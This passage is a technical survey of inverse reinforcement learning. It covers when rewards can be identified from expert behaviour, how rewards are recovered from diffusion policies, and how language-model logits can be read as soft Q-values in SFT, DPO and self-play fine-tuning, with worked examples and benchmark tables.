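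In the two-state task, suppose we know that waiting in A and returning from B both earn zero. The expert waits 43.7% of the time, so $V(A)=0.828+0.9\,V(A)$, which gives 8.28. Then $V(B)=0.9\times8.28=7.46$, and the reward for pressing the button is

$$8.28-0.57-0.9\times7.46\approx1,$$

which is correct.

Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This means we can't detect a wrong anchor from any behaviour in the original environment. If we wrongly assume that waiting in A earns 1, we calculate a reward of 2.9 for pressing the button. The resulting policy still matches the expert's while the door works, but after the door jams the agent presses the button 87% of the time instead of 73%. The method also requires the expert to take the anchor action often enough for us to estimate its probability, and we need some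 knowledge of where the action leads.

GLADIUS, an estimator that Kang describes, trains $Q$ to minimise a cloning loss, $-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, plus the squared gap between the anchor action's implicit reward and its known reward. IQ-Learn's offline objective also includes a cloning loss, but its other term squares the implicit rewards of all the expert's actions, which pulls them towards zero. That can conflict with the cloning loss, as it did for the 80/20 expert. GLADIUS avoids this conflict when the anchor is correct, because the true Q-function minimises both of its terms.

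### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach assumes that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. AIRL, the GAIL variant whose reward formula came up earlier, builds this assumption into its discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced AIRL in 2017, gave the discriminator a score of the form

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $g$ is meant to capture the reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. The discriminator outputs $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s))$. When the learner matches the expert, the best output is one half, which requires $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Kang points out that this is the same information the expert's action probabilities already provide. The benefit of AIRL has to come from splitting the score correctly into $g$ and $h$.

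Kang proves that the split is correct under certain conditions. Suppose the true reward is $r(s)$ and each action leads to a single next state $s'$. Then $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Setting this equal to $f$ and writing $d=h-V$ gives

$$g(s)-r(s)=d(s)-\gamma\,d(s')$$

for every possible transition. The left side is the same for all actions in $s$, so $d$ must have the same value in every state reachable from $s$ in one step. If chains of such links connect all the states, and every state can be reached from some state in one step, then $d$ is constant. In that case $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

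The connection condition can fail in ordinary environments. One example is a grid coloured like a chessboard, on which the agent must move one square at each step. From a black square it can move only to white squares, and from a white square only to black ones, so no chain links the two colours. With $\gamma=0.9$, setting $d$ to 10 on white squares and 0 on black ones adds 10 to the reward of every white square and subtracts 9 from every black one. This doesn't change the agent's behaviour while it has to alternate between colours. But if the altered reward is used in a new version of the grid where the agent can stand still, it will tend to stay on white squares. Adding a "stay" action to the original grid would have linked the colours and removed the ambiguity.

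Kang shows that the other conditions are also necessary. If $g$ can depend on the action, every reward in the shaping family is a solution again. The reward must therefore depend only on the state, so it cannot represent a preference such as saving fuel unless the state includes fuel use. When transitions are random, $h(s')$ varies with the next state while $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ does not, so an exact match may be impossible. Replacing $h(s')$ with its average removes that obstacle, but the reward is then unique only if constants are the only functions with the same average next value under every action. The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact saddle point, which is hard to guarantee when a discriminator and a policy train against each other.

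IQ-Learn's variant for demonstrations without actions, described earlier, also aims at a state-only reward. Garg and colleagues argue that in this setting the best reward in each state is the same for every action. For an idealised version with a non-decreasing $\phi$, they prove that no update increases the objective, which is the divergence between the learner's and the expert's state occupancies, minus the entropy bonus. Their evidence about the reward itself is a picture of a maze in which the reward is high on all sides of the goal, so it doesn't seem to depend on the direction of movement. They did not test the reward under changed dynamics.

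### Several environments

Watching the same expert in more than one environment can also resolve the ambiguity. The expert's behavior in each environment is consistent with a set of rewards, and the true reward must be in every set.

In the two-state task, suppose we also observe the expert after the door jams, when both actions leave it in A. It presses the button 73% of the time, so the reward for pressing must exceed the reward for waiting by 1. In the original family, this difference is

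$$\big(1+b(A)-0.9\,b(B)\big)-\big(b(A)-0.9\,b(A)\big)=1+0.9\,\big(b(A)-b(B)\big).$$

It equals 1 only if $b(A)=b(B)$. The one remaining uncertainty is a constant added to every reward.

This requires an expert that has the same reward in both environments and has already adapted to the change. If the expert kept pressing 56% of the time out of habit, we would infer the wrong reward. The environments must also differ in a way that narrows down the possible rewards. Changing only the starting state would not help here, because the expert's policy and the family of possible rewards would stay the same.

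### Rewards from diffusion policies

Two methods from 2026 recover rewards from diffusion policies, which came up earlier as a strong form of cloning. To turn noise into actions, a diffusion policy learns the score, $\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which is the direction in which a small change to an action makes it more typical of the expert. Since $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and $V$ does not depend on the action,

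$$\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The policy therefore determines the slope of the expert's soft Q-function with respect to the action. Integrating this slope gives $Q$ up to the same unknown offset $b(s)$ in each state.

Ji and colleagues train a single-valued energy function whose gradient supplies the denoising direction. Apart from a scale factor, the negative energy equals $Q(s,a)$ plus a state-dependent offset. They prove that the negative energy ranks actions correctly within a state, but that comparisons between states are ambiguous.

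Ji and colleagues' method, EnergyFlow, uses the negative energy as a reward without subtracting the discounted value of the next state. A state-dependent offset that is harmless in a Q-function can do damage here, because the agent collects it on every visit to a state and nothing is deducted when the agent enters the state. The agent may therefore linger where the offset is high. To reduce this problem, they subtract the average negative energy of 16 random actions in the same state.

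To test these rewards, they trained new agents with SAC for 200,000 steps on two simulated manipulation tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early. Those trained on the centred version did almost as well as those trained on a dense reward from the environment, and adding the environment's success signal worked best. On the nut task, the success rate reached 95.3%, the same as the diffusion policy that the reward came from.

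Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewarding transitions between states, but their formula contains only the current state and action. Up to scale, the centred reward is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ minus the average log-probability of random actions. Subtracting the soft value instead would have given $\log\pi_E$, for which the expert's policy is optimal. Their version also rewards the agent for reaching states where random actions are very unlike the expert's. In manipulation tasks, these may be the states that require precision, which could explain why the reward works, but maximizing it is not guaranteed to produce the expert's policy.

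The method of Chen and colleagues, LFIRL, tries to estimate the missing offset. It has three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Fit a Q-network whose slope matches the diffusion policy's score and which ranks expert actions above slightly altered ones. Then fit a second network to the soft value.
2. Hold both networks fixed and learn $b(s)$ by minimising the squared implicit reward, $\big(Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma[V(s')+b(s')]\big)^2$, over recorded transitions. The Q-values of absorbing states are also pulled towards zero.
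3. Refit the soft value and train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ with the corrected values.

LFIRL saves time by avoiding repeated rounds of policy training. Including the diffusion policy, it took 0.4 hours on the small maze, 1.9 on the kitchen and 1.7 on the robot hand, far less than the IQ-Learn times given earlier. However, it needs recorded transitions from a simple reference policy as well as the demonstrations, and its performance fell when Chen and colleagues halved or quartered the number of demonstrations.

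Chen and colleagues argue that the second stage makes the offset consistent with the dynamics, but every choice of $b$ is consistent with some reward. The squared term favors small rewards, as IQ-Learn's penalty does, but LFIRL applies it after fixing how $Q$ varies between actions, so it cannot distort the policy. Only the absorbing states add knowledge about the reward, and they work much like anchor actions.

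For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues trained new SAC agents on each recovered reward and tested them in the original environment. LFIRL's rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most settings. Performance dropped on every task when they left out the offset $b(s)$. In theory, an agent in the original environment should behave the same with or without the offset, provided absorbing states have the right value. The drop therefore suggests that the offset helps by keeping rewards small and easy for a network to learn, or by correcting the value of absorbing states, and is not evidence that LFIRL has found the expert's own reward.

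## Language models: reading token scores as Q-values

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax of the logits gives each token's probability. The softmax policy of a Q-function has the same form, so we can ask whether the logits are Q-values and whether a reward can be recovered from them.

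### Text generation as a decision process

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. An episode starts with a prompt and ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches a maximum length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a decision process that lacks only a reward.

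Text generation meets several of the earlier conditions automatically. The vocabulary is finite, so the soft value can be computed exactly as a log-sum-exp, and the method needs no separate policy network. Each action leads to only one possible next state, so a single recorded transition gives the exact implied reward, and squaring it adds no variance term.

Discounting fits less well. Work on language models usually sets $\gamma=1$, where the earlier proof that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one breaks down. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove that the correspondence still holds for text. The reason is that responses have a finite length and the value after the last token is zero. The last token's reward therefore equals its Q-value, and we can work backwards from there. In the earlier matrix notation, $P_\pi^H=0$ for responses of at most $H$ tokens,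 so

$$(I-P_\pi)^{-1}=I+P_\pi+\dots+P_\pi^{H-1}.$$

Coverage is a much bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The demonstrations contain almost none of the states a model could reach, so its Q-values at the rest depend on how the network generalises.

### Next-token training as a Q-objective

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict each token of a set of demonstrated responses. This is behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also IQ-Learn without a reward penalty. With $\gamma=1$, sums over tokens replace averages over the normalised occupancy measure, and the objective is

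$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)-V(s_0)\Big].$$

Substituting $Q=V+\log\pi_Q$ makes the values telescope, as in the earlier identity with cloning. Since $V(s_H)=0$, this leaves only the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrated responses, which is the SFT objective. For text, the values cancel within each response, so the cancellation is exact even on a finite sample.

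Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, reached the same conclusion a few months earlier. They applied it to pretraining as well as fine-tuning and called the reward implied by the logits "endogenous".

This reward may not resemble the expert's. Li, Vu and colleagues offer a theorem that bounds the reward's error by a constant times the error in the policy's occupancy measure, but it requires a strongly convex penalty, and SFT matches IQ-Learn only without a penalty. The proof also assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the saddle point, where a squared penalty would make the best reward zero everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned model's logits contain the expert's reward.

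### What the rewards add up to

The implied reward for one token is

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

Summing over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ cancels every value except the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)-V(s_H).$$

If the end state has a value of zero, the difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt equals the difference in their log-likelihoods, so the extracted reward ranks responses exactly as the model's probabilities do. A common mistake with a high probability under the model scores higher than a correct but less probable answer. The end value has to be set by hand because SFT normally provides no target after the end-of-text token.

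The division of the total reward among the tokens depends on the values of the intermediate states, which training does not determine. As with any Q-function, adding the same constant to every logit in a state changes $V$ but not the policy, so the training loss stays the same. Suppose a response has two tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the prompt has a value of zero. The table shows the rewards for three possible values of the state between the tokens.

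| Value of the middle state | Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.41 |
| 5 | −5.11 | 2.70 | −2.41 |
| −5 | 4.89 | −7.30 | −2.41 |

All three rows describe the same model with the same training loss, but which token counts as the bad one depends on the row. Even the ranking of two candidate tokens for the same position can change, because each leads to a different state with its own free value.

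Even the expert's full token probabilities would not determine the state values. A student could in principle learn from these probabilities when the demonstrations come from another language model, although *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed models don't expose their logits.

### Ways of choosing the state values

The simplest choice is to set every state value to zero, which leaves $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the reward. This equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the token's advantage. Adding the same number to every logit in a state doesn't change it, so the data can determine it. But an advantage also includes the expected consequences of a token, so a token that commits the model to a bad sentence gets a low score before the rest of the sentence appears.

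Rafailov and colleagues use this approach to interpret direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. DPO measures everything relative to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. Its reward for a token is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. They prove that this form can represent the preferences produced by any per-token reward, since both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and the prompt's value cancels.

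DPO's loss depends only on the total reward for each response, so any sensible division of that reward among tokens has to come from the network's generalisation. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the position to a management role. The trained model's rewards changed mainly at the altered tokens. Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative.

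They also tested whether searching for likely responses amounts to searching for high rewards, as the theory predicts. On 256 summarisation prompts, keeping the five most likely partial responses at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. They interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues instead keep the state values that the logits happen to give. They acknowledge that even knowing the expert's policy completely would not identify the true reward, so they bound the error in comparisons between two responses. If the model's log-probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every token, the predicted probability of preferring one response is off by at most $\alpha H\epsilon/2$, where $\alpha$ is the entropy weight and $H$ is the number of tokens. An error in a probability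 can't exceed 1, so with $\alpha=1$ and $H=500$ the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.004.

They also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves the bound on the model's loss of return from quadratic to linear in the response length. Keeping the original entropy bonus would not improve the model, because it is already optimal for the reward plus that bonus. Any gain must come from weakening or dropping the bonus, and doing so pushes the model towards its most probable responses.

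*LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a language model's logits remove the ambiguity and yield a unique reward of minimal size. It argues that the logits determine the state values up to a constant. That is true of a given set of logits, but many sets of logits give the same probabilities and the same training loss. Next-token training does not select the smallest reward, and the values a particular network ends up with depend on its initialisation and architecture as well as the data.

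The evidence on how well extracted rewards work is mixed. In experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues, the endogenous reward beat prompting a language model to act as a judge, and could even beat reward models trained on human preferences. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that rewards computed from a model's token probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from a dedicated output layer, especially on unfamiliar data. This holds even when both kinds of reward model use the same training data, loss function and underlying language model. *rePIRL* (ICML 2026) uses ideas from inverse reinforcement learning to train a model that rewards individual reasoning steps, with few assumptions about the expert.

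### Training on the extracted reward

Li, Vu and colleagues drop the state values and compare the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through its own fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. The subtraction also removes a bias towards short responses, which exists because log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total.

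Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the fine-tuned model and samples responses from it to the same prompts. It then adjusts the probability of each token according to the undiscounted sum of the rewards from that token onwards.

In effect, the algorithm extrapolates the second half of fine-tuning. If training penalises the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model with weight $\beta$, the best policy over whole responses is proportional to

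$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca data set and four pretrained models. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of its SFT version on three benchmarks, and a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The last column gives MT-Bench scores out of ten, before and after the new training.

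| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74 → 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83 → 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23 → 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32 → 5.54 |

The gains are consistent and come from data the models had already seen. But GPT-4 is known to rate longer answers higher, so part of the improvement could be due to length.

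When the reward was $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone, without the comparison with the halfway copy, win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, so the models were no better than after SFT and often worse. A halfway copy worked better than an earlier one, which gives large, noisy rewards, or a later one, which is too similar to the final model.

Putting the state values back into the reward lowered win rates by about two to nine points. In theory, the state values should not change the expected gradient, because they shift the return from step $t$ by $V(s_t)$, which does not depend on the token chosen there. The drop probably comes from extra noise.

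The same reasoning applies to a version that gives each response its whole reward at the end. This version differs from the token-by-token one only by rewards earned before the current token, so the expected gradient is again the same. Yet on Mistral-7B it won 46.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 61.0% for the token-by-token version. On Gemma-3-4B the gap was small, 65.6% against 66.7%. Dividing the reward among tokens seems to help by making training less noisy, and it can do this even if the division doesn't match the expert's own reward.

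Li, Vu and colleagues also bound how much of an improvement on $\hat r$ carries over to the true reward $r$. The guaranteed improvement shrinks by $2H$ times the largest per-token error. For responses of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token lowers the guarantee by about 20 units of return.

### Letting a penalty set the state values

A reward penalty gives the training data some influence over the state values. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues fine-tuned language models with the chi-squared version of IQ-Learn in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They used the form of its objective given earlier for expert data alone, which is the next-token loss plus $\lambda$ times the average squared implied reward. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary next-token training.

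As with the deterministic experts discussed earlier, this penalty would not affect the policy if the Q-function were a full table and each prompt had only one demonstrated response. For $\gamma=1$, we could set

$$V(s_t)=-\sum_{k=t}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_k\mid s_k),$$

which makes every implied reward zero whatever the policy. In a neural network the same logits determine both $V$ and the policy, so the penalty acts as a regulariser. It trains each state's value to predict how improbable the rest of the demonstrated text will be.

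Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation and school mathematics, and a PaLM 2 model on those tasks and translation. Used as a regulariser, IQ-Learn gave small but notable gains over next-token training and produced more varied responses. On English-to-German translation, $\lambda=0.5$ raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Other values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1 gave similar gains. IQ-Learn also avoided the overfitting that occurred with next-token training on small subsets of the summarisation data.

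The penalty slowed updates only slightly on the smallest T5 model, from 189 to 196 milliseconds, but on the largest it slowed them from 1,031 to 1,355 milliseconds.

GAIL was much harder to train, and very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2. It had to start from a model already trained on next-token prediction. A language model can end an episode at any step by writing the end-of-text token, so the reward biases described earlier are especially strong. Negative rewards can teach the model to stop at once, and positive rewards often made it write to the maximum length.

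Adding the learner's own responses to training made IQ-Learn's output more varied but barely improved its task performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest the improvement was small because a model cannot delete a token it has written. In a toy task where the agent could go back after a mistake, online training raised the success rate by more than 11% over offline training. The difference was much smaller when the agent could not go back. They point to earlier work that gave language models a backspace token.

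They also checked whether the implied rewards from the online version track quality, using rank correlations between the responses' total rewards and their task scores.

| Task and measure | IQ-Learn | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics (accuracy with calculator) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The state values may explain part of this difference. The correlations compare responses to different prompts, so $V(x)$ does not cancel from the totals. Next-token training leaves $V(x)$ arbitrary, but the penalty makes it an estimate of how improbable a good response to that prompt is. The total then measures whether a response is more or less likely than expected. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that the correlations were consistent only when training included the learner's own responses.

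### Self-play fine-tuning as adversarial imitation

Another way to avoid dividing credit among tokens is to treat a whole response as a single action. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this simplification to analyse SPIN, a 2024 method for further improving a model with a fixed set of demonstrations. In each round of SPIN, the current model $\pi_k$ generates a response to every training prompt. Training then raises the next model's log-likelihood of the demonstrated response relative to that of the generated one.

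This is a game between a reward and a policy. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)},$$

and training raises it on demonstrations and lowers it on the model's own responses, as GAIL's discriminator does. If the policy player maximises this reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_k$, its best response is proportional to $\pi_k e^{r/\beta}$, which is just $\pi$. A single network therefore supplies both the reward and the policy, much as a Q-function does in IQ-Learn.

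Li, Zhang and colleagues show that SPIN minimises total variation or KL divergence, depending on its loss function, but places no explicit limit on the reward. Their alternative, SPIF, bounds the best reward with the mixture penalty from LS-IQ. As in LS-IQ, a squared loss pulls the reward towards $1/c$ on demonstrations and $-1/c$ on the learner's own responses. SPIF also adds a term that keeps the new model close to the previous one.

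They fine-tuned three models on 50,000 conversations from the UltraChat data set. The table gives the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks after three rounds of self-play and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SPACE is another self-play method.

| Model and test | Base | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
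| Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.4 | 36.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

SPIF came first in every row, though its lead over SPACE was less than one point in three of the five. It also trained more steadily than SPIN, whose gradients fell in size from about 10,000 to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed between roughly 10 and 100.

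Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to the bounded reward. Their convergence bound tightens as the reward limit shrinks, but it applies to the average over many rounds, while the experiments evaluate the last model after three. The targets may also be unreachable. With their settings of $c=2$ and $\beta=0.001$, a demonstrated response earns the target reward of 0.5 only if its log-likelihood rises by 500. A response whose log-likelihood starts at $-200$ can rise by at most 200, because log-likelihood cannot exceed zero.

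Treating self-play as imitation also implies that a model can learn nothing more from the demonstrations once it matches them. In a six-round test on Qwen3-4B, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third round.
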